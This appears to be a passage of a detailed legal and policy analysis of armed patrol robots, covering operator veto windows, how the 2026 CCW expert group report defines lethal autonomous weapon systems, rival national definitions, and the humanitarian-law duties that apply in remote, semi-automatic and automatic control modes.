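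Interface design can also help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a machine's advice, but this may have little effect. Their own participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. For a patrol robot, better evidence would probably help more, such as a sharper image, a replay of the previous 20 seconds and a second camera angle. The screen should also display "person detected" instead of "target", because the software has only established that a person is there.

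A cautious default is also useful. *Foundation models on the bridge* proposes that a ship in an unclear situation make one safe manoeuvre while its supervisor catches up. A patrol robot could sound a warning or withdraw behind cover while it waits for a decision. This would make an 80-second wait less dangerous without letting the gun fire sooner.

Some of the most important decisions may be made before any alert, since a diligent operator who follows a bad rule can still approve bad targets. Early reports claimed that Israeli personnel had only seconds to check targets suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. They also note that the organisation is at fault if its procedures require soldiers to trust software more than the software's accuracy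 warrants.

Limits on time and area are the most reliable remedy for overload because they reduce the number of decisions. An army could confine the robots to a fenced zone that civilians cannot easily enter, or arm only one robot at a time. Training might shorten a review, but an operator cannot complete four 20-second reviews in 30 seconds. An operator is guaranteed time to review every alert only if the number of alerts that could arrive together, multiplied by the review time, does not exceed the veto window. With the figures above, one operator could supervise only one patrol robot with its switch on "fires by itself".

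To supervise all four robots in automatic mode, the operator would need a veto window of 80 seconds. If each robot waited the full 80 seconds before firing, the first three would fire later than under semi-automatic control, where the operator could approve their shots after 20, 40 and 60 seconds. Automatic fire would then lose its speed advantage, which was the main reason for using it.

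## When a ground robot counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system

Paragraph 25 of the expert group's 2026 report is the closest thing to an internationally agreed test for a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). A ground robot meets the test if it can find, choose and attack a target without an operator's intervention. A robot that needs approval for every target is therefore not a LAWS, but one that can fire by itself generally is, even if its operator can veto an attack. Robots whose ability to fire by themselves can be switched off are harder to classify, because the test is about what a robot is capable of, and it is debatable whether a robot is capable of something its owner has turned off.

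### The text and how it changed

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the opening sentence of paragraph 25, which first describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The parts do not have to share a chassis, so a gun on a robot, a camera on a mast and target-recognition software in a bunker could form one system.

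The combination must also be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It needs all three abilities, so a robot that finds and tracks people but cannot fire without a command does not qualify. Driving is not one of the three. A crude gun that fires at anything warm probably does identify targets, even if its maker argues otherwise, because matching a heat source to a stored profile is a rudimentary form of identification and the paragraph expressly covers systems that work from target characteristics set in advance.

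The engagement must be one that "results in loss of life" and is possible "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An operator who only steers the robot operates it in the everyday sense, but does not intervene in identifying, selecting or engaging a target.

Three sub-paragraphs qualify this sentence. Under the first part of (a), a system remains a LAWS even if people set beforehand a range of potential targets or their characteristics. The second part excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Under (b), a system remains a LAWS even if a particular use of it kills no one. Under (c), states may revise the characterization later.

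An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dates from December 2025 and differs in several ways:

| Element | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Effect for a ground robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" | Looser networks of sensors and guns may count |
| Ability | "Can" identify, select and engage | "Is capable of" doing so | Probably none |
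| Deadly effect | Only in the word "lethal" and a sub-paragraph | Also in the opening sentence | A robot that cannot kill is more clearly outside |
| Human role | No intervention "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by a human "operating the system" | Probably none |
| Targets | Setting parameters does not exclude a system | Same, but choosing a specific target or group does | Human-chosen targets provide a way out |

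The changes came in stages. Another paper by Sari (2026) quotes an intermediate version that kept "functionally integrated" and "can" but had already dropped the reference to executing the tasks.

The most contested addition was the reference to deadly effect. On 31 August, four days before adoption, the Chair of the expert group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed adding "with lethal force" because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, records the debate. Panama asked whether the paragraph would still cover a weapon that took a civilian's limb but did not kill them. Switzerland suggested "with force" and Brazil "physical force". South Korea replied that the word "can" solved the problem, since a weapon able to kill would still count when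 it only injured someone.

The final wording, "results in loss of life", looks worse on this point than the phrase it replaced. Under a literal reading, nobody could classify a robot until it had killed someone, a problem Pakistan raised during the debate. The Chair addressed this in his explanation before adoption.

### The Chair's recorded understanding

A few hours before the group adopted the report, the Chair read out the understandings behind the group's work. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, "including the manner of engagement". A 12.7 mm machine gun can kill, so a robot carrying one satisfies this part of the test even if it has never fired.

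He also said that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function affects whether the paragraph covers it, and he noted that the group had considered proposals based on both and not adopted them. The maker of an armed patrol robot therefore can't exclude it from the category by saying it was designed mainly for surveillance.

China had made the most explicit of those proposals on 31 August, when it asked to limit the paragraph to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a device for marking or illuminating targets that might kill someone in extreme circumstances. The Chair replied that the German 88 mm gun of the Second World War was built to shoot down aircraft but proved extremely effective against tanks. He added that design intentions are not always clear.

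China's example shows that borderline systems are hard to classify. A turret that fires automatically, but only at drones, could still kill a person standing behind one, so in a loose sense it is capable of an engagement that results in loss of life. Czechia did not want air defences, or the active protection systems that shoot down missiles aimed at vehicles, to fall into the category automatically. The Chair's explanation does not specify how likely or how direct the death has to be, though this matters little for a robot built to detect people.

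The explanation is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, because the Chair gave it in a formal session and invited comments, and only Turkey spoke. But its authority is limited, because it is not part of paragraph 25, and silence from delegations hurrying to finish a report is weaker evidence than agreement.

The transcript was also produced by speech-recognition software, and the United Nations warns that it is not an official record and that the source recording has since been shortened. In the transcript of 31 August, "lethal force" sometimes appears as "little force". The word "not" is missing from Mexico's proposed version of sub-paragraph (a), which therefore appears to include the systems Mexico meant to exclude. The exact words of the Chair's explanation need to be checked against an official record or the original audio before they are relied on.

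### A category of targets or a specific group

Under sub-paragraph (a), an operator who tells a robot to attack "enemy soldiers" only sets a category, while one who tells it to attack the five soldiers visible behind a wall determines a specific group.

The Chair explained that a specific group is one the personnel have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A system that itself works out which objects within a category to engage remains a LAWS. Permission for the hypothetical patrol robot to fire at anyone within range until morning therefore covers a category rather than a specific group.

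Several delegations, including Bangladesh and Panama, thought the phrase "specific group of targets" was too loose. They preferred "group of specific targets" because it would require a human to determine each member of the group. The Chair had chosen the original word order deliberately, arguing that the word "group" would add nothing if every member had to be a specific target.

The difference in wording matters when a group changes after an officer has identified it as a target. For example, an officer might identify a squad of five in a trench, and a sixth person, perhaps a medic or a farmer looking for shelter, might climb in before the robot attacks. That person was never a target under Bangladesh's wording, but under the adopted wording someone could argue that the officer chose "the people in the trench" and that the sixth person had joined them. The better reading is that the officer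 chose only the squad. If the robot can't distinguish the newcomer from the squad, it is determining for itself who belongs to the target group, and the exclusion should no longer apply.

States also disagreed about timing. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. To meet this concern, the Chair proposed on 31 August that personnel would also have to determine "the moment of engagement". Pakistan welcomed this and read the two conditions as cumulative. Singapore objected that nobody can specify exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Turkey warned that the wording would classify ordinary fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch, as LAWS. The United Kingdom then suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

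Suppose the patrol robot's operator chooses a particular enemy truck at dusk, and the robot fires when the truck drives out at dawn, now carrying a family. If only the choice of target matters, the robot falls outside the characterization because a human chose the truck. If timing matters too, the robot probably falls within it because the robot determined when to fire. The Chair's final explanation addresses the choice of targets but not timing, so any condition on timing has to come from the official text of sub-paragraph (a). An attack on the truck at dawn could be unlawful however the robot is classified.

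### Remote, semi-automatic and automatic control

A robot that can only be operated by remote control falls outside paragraph 25, because the operator selects the target and fires, and the robot cannot do either on its own. This is still the case if the robot automatically stabilises the gun or highlights people in the video.

A robot under semi-automatic control is not a lethal autonomous weapon system, because it cannot engage without the operator's intervention and because the operator, by approving a target, determines which specific one it attacks. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute for peace research, concluded that the group's earlier draft would not cover software that only informs targeting decisions, even though some critics think such software raises similar concerns. Australia likewise told the group that it understood the text was not intended for decision-support systems.

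This leaves a gap where approval is only a formality. An operator who accepts every alert without looking at the picture has intervened, because the gun would not have fired otherwise. It is more doubtful that the operator has *determined* the target, since the verb suggests some choice. But paragraph 25 sets no minimum standard of attention, and the test in its opening sentence is only whether the robot can do without the intervention. A robot with an inattentive operator is therefore probably not a LAWS, although its victims may be no safer. Requirements for human judgement appear elsewhere in the group's elements.

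A ground robot under supervised automatic control counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system because, although an operator can veto an attack, the robot can complete it if the operator does nothing. A robot under automatic control counts for the same reason, unless personnel have chosen the specific target or group.

Some robots sold as semi-automatic would also qualify. A robot can attack without human intervention if it fires by itself when its radio link fails, or if its software applies an operator's approval to fire on one person to the next person as well. The case is less clear if the software does this only because of a rare fault, because "capable of" normally refers to what a machine can do in working order.

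### Sensors and guns in a network

Sari's first objection concerns the words "operating together". In his view, the earlier wording, which required functional integration, implied that a component was necessary for the weapon to operate. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon system. The new wording has no such limit. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it, and whichever gun is closest may fire, so the combination of components can change from one attack to the next.

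The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one and is easier to understand and translate. Brazil and Pakistan accepted it because it covers systems whose parts are in different places. Sari is right that the new phrase is looser, but it still excludes many systems because the whole combination must be able to identify, select and engage targets. A network that waits for a person before firing is not a LAWS, however many sensors it has.

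An evaluator should examine a ground robot's network as well as the vehicle, because the robot's specification may not show whether it is part of a LAWS. Suppose the patrol robot had no recognition software and fired at coordinates it received by radio. If a soldier sent the coordinates, the robot would be under remote control. If a computer on a watchtower detected people and sent coordinates automatically, the tower and the robot together would be a LAWS, though neither would be one alone.

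Sari's second objection is that a test based on capability may cover too much. A camera or an analysis program could become part of a weapon system merely because it *may* supply data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to include it in a legal review under Article 36. He doubts that anyone intended this. An army could limit its reviews to the combinations it plans to connect, but a strict reading of "capable" might not allow this.

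### Does a disabled automatic mode count?

The patrol robot's switch is the simplest case of this question. With the switch on "operator approves", the robot cannot attack anyone the operator has not approved, but turning the switch takes only a second. In ordinary language, a machine is capable of what it can do at the turn of a switch, just as a parked car is capable of 150 km/h. On that view, the robot is a LAWS in both positions. The Chair's insistence on "what a system is capable of doing" strongly supports this view.

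The best textual argument against this conclusion comes from sub-paragraph (a). Its exclusion depends on what personnel do in "the attack", which seems to refer to a particular attack rather than to what the machine can do in general. If an operator determines the specific target every time, the exclusion would seem to apply every time, whatever the other switch position allows. Turkey described the sentence as an exclusion clause during the negotiations. Czechia argued that the functions people and machines perform in a given operation should count, as well as the technical architecture.

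A robot that can be switched to an automatic mode has the relevant capability, so an army should treat it as a lethal autonomous weapon system when it tests the robot, trains its operators and decides where to send it. If the operator approves each target in a particular attack, the army can reasonably argue that the robot falls outside the definition for that attack. To support this, the army needs evidence that the automatic mode was off and that the operator approved each shot, such as a log of the switch's position and the approvals.

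Locks and software updates make classification harder because "capable" doesn't specify when a robot must be able to fire by itself. Almost any robot with a camera, a motorised gun and a computer could do so if somebody wrote the software. Counting all such robots would include most remotely controlled armed robots and defeat the purpose of the category. But if only the current setting counted, a state could own thousands of robots with a finished automatic mode and have no LAWS until it switched that mode on.

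A ground robot can reasonably be counted as a lethal autonomous weapon system if it and its weapons together already have everything needed to function as one. Paragraph 25 describes weapons and components that operate together, so installed software counts as a component even if it is locked, but software that nobody has installed does not.

| State of the automatic mode | Is the robot "capable"? | Argument on the other side |
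|---|---|---|
| The operator can switch it on | Yes | A human chooses every target while it is off |
| A commander or army workshop can unlock it | Yes | Orders may make its use very unlikely |
| Only the manufacturer can unlock it | Probably, because the software is aboard | The army cannot make the robot fire by itself |
| An update is ready but not installed | Not yet | Installation might take minutes |
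| The software does not exist | No | Somebody could write it |

The weakest distinction in this table is between the third and fourth rows, because a mode that needs a code from the manufacturer may take as long to put into use as one that needs a download. An alternative is to treat both as capable whenever the army could have the mode working before its next mission. That test follows the danger more closely, but it depends on delivery times and contracts, whereas an inspector with access to the robot can establish what software is on it.

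A permanent change to the hardware should carry more weight in a robot's classification than a password. If the firing circuit closes only when an operator holds down a physical button, and the software cannot bypass that button, someone would have to rewire the robot before an automatic mode could fire the gun. The old dispute over South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry would therefore depend on whether the company removed the automatic mode or only told soldiers not to use it, since only removal changes the machine.

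Software updates need their own rule. The December draft called for states to review modifications that significantly affect how existing LAWS identify, select and engage targets. The word "existing" leaves out what may be the most important update, one that turns an ordinary remotely controlled robot into a LAWS. The draft's general provision on legal reviews during development and acquisition might cover that update, but only if the army regards new software as the acquisition of a new weapon.

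### Capability or use

The argument for defining LAWS by capability is that an army needs to know whether special rules apply before the first attack, when it tests the weapon, writes its manuals and trains its operators. Under a definition based on use, it would know only when someone switched the robot to autonomous mode, and possibly only afterwards. Such a definition would also be easy to evade, since a government could describe every robot as semi-automatic and change the setting in wartime, when outsiders are least able to check.

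A capability-based definition also affects what manufacturers build. If a finished automatic mode brings a robot into a regulated category, a manufacturer that sees no need for the mode has a reason to leave it out. A use-based definition gives no such reason, because including the mode doesn't change the robot's classification.

Advocates of a use-based definition can reply that the danger to a civilian comes from what the robot does. Someone walking past the patrol robot while an operator approves each shot faces the same risk as someone walking past a robot with no automatic mode, apart from the chance that the switch is in the wrong position. A capability test nevertheless puts the two robots in different classes. It may also cover long-established defences such as the Patriot air-defence system, which has an automatic mode and so, on the Chair's reading, would apparently be a LAWS even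 with a crew approving every launch.

Defining a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) by how the robot is used also gives owners an incentive to leave it on the safer setting, "operator approves", because it would then not be classified as a LAWS. If the robot counted as a LAWS in both switch positions, classification would give them no such incentive.

How much the disagreement matters depends on the rules attached to the definition. Most of the restrictions in the December draft concerned how states use LAWS. A broad definition adds little burden under such rules, because an army that keeps the patrol robot set to require approval would have little trouble complying. The draft also called on states not to make, acquire or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. The breadth of the definition matters much more for rules about possession and trade, so states have a stronger reason to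 dispute it.

Capability is the better basis for a general definition, provided that the rules for each attack take account of the mode in use. Its main practical weakness is that verifying what a robot's software can do may require access to the code. Turkey stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A use-based definition has the same problem, because the logs that show who approved a shot are usually secret too.

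### Competing definitions

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons is broader than paragraph 25 in one respect, because it does not require the force to be lethal. A robot that chose people by itself and fired rubber bullets at them would qualify even if the bullets could never kill. The definition describes what a weapon does after someone has activated it, so the robot's operating mode also matters.

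In August 2026 the ICRC still supported the group's wording, calling draft paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urging states not to reduce its scope (ICRC, 2026). It said its working paper also recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used" to target humans directly, so either design or use would be enough for the ban to apply. Under the Chair's reading, design purpose cannot narrow the category, while the ICRC would use it to widen a ban.

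Russia's definition has been narrower. In a 2019 working paper, it described a LAWS as an unmanned technical device, other than ordnance, intended to carry out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. Read strictly, the last condition would exclude a robot whose operator drives it to a crossroads before its software takes over the gun, and probably supervised automatic control as well. In the final negotiations, however, Russia asked to restore the word "can" and to keep the three critical functions as a description of the system's capability. It therefore accepted, and helped to preserve, the capability-based approach that now makes the patrol robot's switch so important.

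China set out an exceptionally narrow list of features in a 2018 position paper:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims indiscriminately, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that exceed human expectations.

Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. A gun that kills indiscriminately and that nobody can switch off would endanger the army's own troops, and using it would already be unlawful. If a weapon must have all five features to count, a working stop button excludes the patrol robot, even if it chooses people and shoots them. The list may help identify weapons that states should ban outright, but it is a poor way to identify robots that select their own targets.

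The table shows how each definition applies to the patrol robot, assuming that the switch works as advertised, an operator supervises the automatic mode, and the robot has a working stop control.

| Definition | Switch on "operator approves" | Switch on "fires by itself" |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 25, on the Chair's reading | Yes, because the other mode is available | Yes |
| Paragraph 25, if the exclusion applies attack by attack | No | Yes, unless personnel chose the specific target or group |
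| ICRC definition | No, judged by the active mode | Yes |
| Russia, 2019 | No | Probably not, because an operator is involved |
| China, 2018 | No | No |

China and Russia both joined the consensus on the 2026 report, but they may still hold their earlier views. Sub-paragraph (c) allows any state to argue for a different characterization in later negotiations.

### Legal force and the next negotiations

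The report is not a treaty, and adopting it by consensus did not make paragraph 25 a binding definition. Just before adoption, Turkey said it was joining the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. This matters to Turkey because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Turkey also regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to revision, and does not want the group's work to become a step towards binding rules.

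Other states wanted to take that step. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 had done so by the day the report was adopted, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The UN General Assembly had also called on the treaty's members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

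Supporters of a treaty had reservations about the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

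The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, the treaty members' meeting in November 2026, "consider and endorse" the elements. A state can support that endorsement without supporting a new treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting that it hoped for an endorsement, but in the same speech it rejected the need for new restrictions and argued that LAWS could reduce the harm done in war.

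The conference ended on 21 November without authorising treaty negotiations. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference decides by consensus, so a majority could not authorise negotiations.

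The expert group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, but its new mandate for 2027 and 2028 is to draft the instrument itself. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that it included no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

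It is unconfirmed whether the conference endorsed the elements, including paragraph 25. Jurist reported the new mandate in its account of the final document but did not mention an endorsement, and a mandate to continue the work does not necessarily imply endorsement. An endorsement would give paragraph 25 more political weight and make it harder for a state to reopen the wording, but it would not make the paragraph binding. Negotiators could still narrow the characterization in 2027 or 2028, for example by exempting defensive systems or bringing back China's test of design purpose. Anyone who classifies a robot under paragraph 25 should therefore record which version of the text they used, the robot's software version, and what it would take to turn on its automatic mode.

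## What the law of armed conflict requires in each control mode

The law of armed conflict (IHL) places the same duties on the people who use an armed robot in every control mode. The mode affects who makes each judgement and how much that person can know at the time. A remote operator can look at a person before deciding whether to shoot, but under automatic control someone has to decide before that person appears.

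Duties under international humanitarian law (IHL) never pass to the machine. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS describes IHL as binding states, parties to a conflict and individuals, which in effect excludes machines. The ICRC holds that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgment. Software that recognises civilians well can help them make it, but they must still know how far to trust the software.

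### Who has to judge, and when

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Additional Protocol I adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A remote operator applies this rule while watching the live feed, and under semi-automatic control the operator applies it when approving a target.

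Recognition software typically produces a confidence score, so under automatic control someone has to turn the rule about doubt into a numerical threshold. If a well-calibrated system fires on people it scores at 90%, about one in ten of them will not be soldiers. No treaty sets an acceptable figure, so whoever chooses the threshold makes a legal judgement, perhaps months before the attack.

Judging proportionality means comparing the expected civilian harm with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A camera can show only some of the information needed for this comparison. Killing a lone sentry may bring a large advantage an hour before an assault and almost none once the commander has called it off. Software could count bystanders, but someone who knows the plan has to judge the military advantage of the shot.

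The gun on the hypothetical patrol robot also makes the risk to civilians harder to assess. A 12.7 mm bullet can go through a car and stays dangerous for several kilometres, so a sensor that detects people at 400 m gives little idea of who is behind the target.

The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. They must also warn civilians whom an attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.

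What is feasible depends on the circumstances, and using a robot changes them. A soldier who waits for a better look at a figure in a doorway may be killed, whereas an operator in a bunker who waits risks only the machine. The law can therefore require the operator to wait longer, unless the delay would endanger people the robot is protecting.

| Duty | Remote control | Semi-automatic control | Automatic control |
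|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Operator, while watching the target | Operator, when approving the target | Whoever switches the mode on, using test results and knowledge of the area |
| Proportionality | Operator for each shot, within the commander's plan | Operator, if the picture also shows the surroundings | Commander and operator, in advance, for everything the robot might attack |
| Precautions | Operator verifies and can stop firing | Operator verifies and can refuse or withdraw approval | Planners set limits, and someone watches for changes and can stop the robot |

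Supervised automatic control gives the operator a late chance to cancel an attack. But the robot will fire if the operator is busy with another alert, so whoever switches it on should first be satisfied that its attacks would be lawful even if nobody vetoed them.

These three duties are part of customary law, so they bind even states that never joined Additional Protocol I. They also apply in civil wars.

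### How early the last human judgement can come

States disagree about whether a person has to be involved when the machine selects a target and fires. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert group asked them whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight at those stages, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier.

According to a United Nations transcript from the group's final week, Singapore argued that constant human control is impossible in air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds. Israel said that people may exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. The ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

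The ICRC has pressed for stricter rules than most governments have, so its agreement on this point is good evidence that automatic control is not unlawful in itself. But Singapore's example does little to justify automatic fire by a robot guarding a road, because a person walking at 5 km/h takes nearly five minutes to cover 400 m, which usually leaves time for someone to look.

The ICRC's reference to a specific attack also raises a problem for long permissions to fire. If an operator switches the patrol robot to "fires by itself" at dusk and back at dawn, a single judgement has to cover anyone who turns up during the night. Suppose civilians pass at random, on average once an hour. About ten will pass during a ten-hour night, so the operator cannot reasonably expect the road to stay empty. If the permission lasts only 20 minutes, there is about a 72% chance that no civilian passes, and the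 operator can improve those odds by checking the road first.

A time limit helps the operator, who can know far more about the next 20 minutes than about the whole night, but it does not help the robot tell a farmer from a soldier.

### Surrender and wounds

An enemy soldier can stop being a lawful target in a moment. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes people who clearly express an intention to surrender and people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, that a person is out of the fight.

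Surrender has no fixed signal. Soldiers may raise their hands, drop their weapons or wave something white, and the Russians who surrendered to Ukrainian robots in 2025 signaled it by writing on cardboard. Someone has to notice and understand the signal before the gun fires.

How much an operator could see at 400 m depends on the camera, which the patrol robot's specification does not describe. If the camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 10-degree field of view, the image spans about 70 m at that distance, or 27 pixels per metre. A standing adult would be about 49 pixels tall, and an open hand about three pixels wide. The operator could probably see raised arms in good light but could not tell whether a hand was empty. At 100 m the hand would be 11 pixels wide.

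Under remote control, the operator can hold fire and move the robot closer. Under semi-automatic control, the target may surrender between the operator's approval and the shot, so the operator needs a live picture and a way to withdraw approval until the gun fires. Under automatic control, the software would have to recognise surrender unaided. Training it to spot raised hands would cover the most common signal, but the software would miss the cardboard and might miss a man whose injured arm stays at his side.

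Wounds are harder to recognise. On a thermal image, a person lying still could be an unconscious soldier, a sniper or a frightened villager. Even a skilled operator may be unable to tell which, but can wait and watch, use a loudspeaker or ask for a view from a drone.

The first burst may also wound a lawful target so that it becomes unlawful to fire at them again. A robot that keeps firing until a shape disappears from its sensors would do so without checking for this change. Under semi-automatic control, each approval should cover one short burst, after which the operator looks again.

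Automatic fire can be defended by comparison with artillery, whose crews also cannot see anyone surrender but which the law does not forbid for that reason. The comparison is fair for a short attack on a position whose occupants are shooting. It is much weaker for a sentry robot that faces one person at a time all night, because a human sentry in the same place would see the raised hands. An army that chooses to replace that sentry with a sensor that recognises less will find it hard to satisfy the words "should be recognized".

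The robot cannot search a prisoner or lead one away safely, but a person who has clearly surrendered and stopped fighting is protected anyway. The parties must also search for and collect the wounded after a fight. With the switch on "fires by itself", the patrol robot might shoot the medics sent to collect them, so someone would need to switch it off before the medics entered its range.

Nothing in the patrol robot's specification suggests that its software can recognise people who are surrendering or injured. Unless tests show otherwise, its users cannot rely on it to spare them in automatic mode. They would have to keep someone watching who can stop the gun in time, or switch the robot out of automatic mode.

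### What the expert group agreed on human control

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS called "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then listed measures that states "should" take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the scale of the operation, including the types of targets, its duration, its area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously.
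- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The adopted report still requires human control, but changes the phrase to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the new word order because it thought the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the system. The United States had wanted a larger change. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, it proposed at the March session to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Keeping the word "control" was therefore a modest success for the states that opposed the US proposal.

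Other parts of the text came out weaker. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text in private. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The table draws on that account, the draft and the public sessions.

| Element | December 2025 draft | Known outcome in September 2026 |
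|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | "Needed" | Still required, as "control and human judgement" |
| Limits on target types, time and area | "Should" | Measures of control remain; exact limits unconfirmed |
| Limit on number of engagements | "Should" | Absent from the text debated in the final week; return unconfirmed |
| Human control over changes to mission parameters | "Should" | Provision on mission parameters remained hours before adoption |
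| Ability to deactivate | "Should" | Final wording unconfirmed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | "Should" | Cut |
| Applying the rules in design and development | "Must" | References to design and development cut |
| Not making or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully | "Shall" | Cut |
| Legal review | "Should" | "Must" |

A limit on the number of engagements can prevent harm that limits on time and area would allow. Suppose the patrol robot has permission to fire for five minutes inside a small zone, and a dozen villagers run into the zone to escape shelling. The time and area limits would allow the robot to shoot at all of them. If it had to stop after one engagement until an operator reviewed the result, a mistake would be limited to that engagement. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked to restore the limit on engagements.

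A comparison with the December draft misses some cuts. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticized that draft for having already dropped a call for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The terms evidently returned during 2026, because IANS reports that revisions on the last day removed "predictable" and "reliable", and that the final report also dropped explainability and traceability.

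IANS also reports that a requirement for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack was removed. The December draft had no such explicit requirement, only the human assessment of legal obligations, so either negotiators added the requirement later or the Post described that assessment more concretely than the draft did.

These deletions do not repeal any existing law. Attackers must still do everything feasible to verify a target, and still nobody can anticipate the effects of a robot that behaves unpredictably. But critics lost an agreed standard to cite when a government claims that its robot is controllable enough.

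### "Must", "should" and proposals for new law

The group dropped a paragraph over the choice between "shall" and "should". Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making or transferring lethal autonomous weapons systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this decision.

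"Must" is the stronger word in the adopted elements, but it does not create a duty by itself, as Turkey stressed before adoption. When a "must" paragraph repeats the duty of distinction, that duty is binding because it is already law.

The status of the control measures is more contested. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC replied to such doubts that every measure is required for autonomous weapons, although the details will vary, and that militaries already take such measures with existing weapons. Its best argument is that an army that sets no limit on time or area will find it hard to explain how it anticipated a robot's effects. That supports requiring some effective set of limits, but it does not show that existing law requires every measure.

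The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A farmhouse is a military objective only while soldiers use it, and may be a home again by the time the robot fires. Existing law allows attacks on tanks and on farmhouses that soldiers are using, so this restriction would be new.

### The weapon review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article binds only parties to the Protocol, which include Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel or Turkey. Some non-parties review weapons under their own policies, but there is disagreement over whether customary law requires non-parties to do so. Turkey stated for the record that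 accepting the group's text did not mean accepting its provisions as settled customary law.

Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military target, and whether they can limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused. For an autonomous robot, they examine the software, sensors and operating procedures as well as the gun. The ICRC warns that a system whose functioning changes through machine learning after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because its user can no longer understand or predict what it will do.

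Reviewers need to make a separate finding for each mode a user can select, because the evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. When the patrol robot's switch is set to "operator approves", they would test whether operators can identify people through the camera and withdraw approval in time. If operators can do both, reviewers could find the mode lawful for ordinary use, subject to limits on range or visibility.

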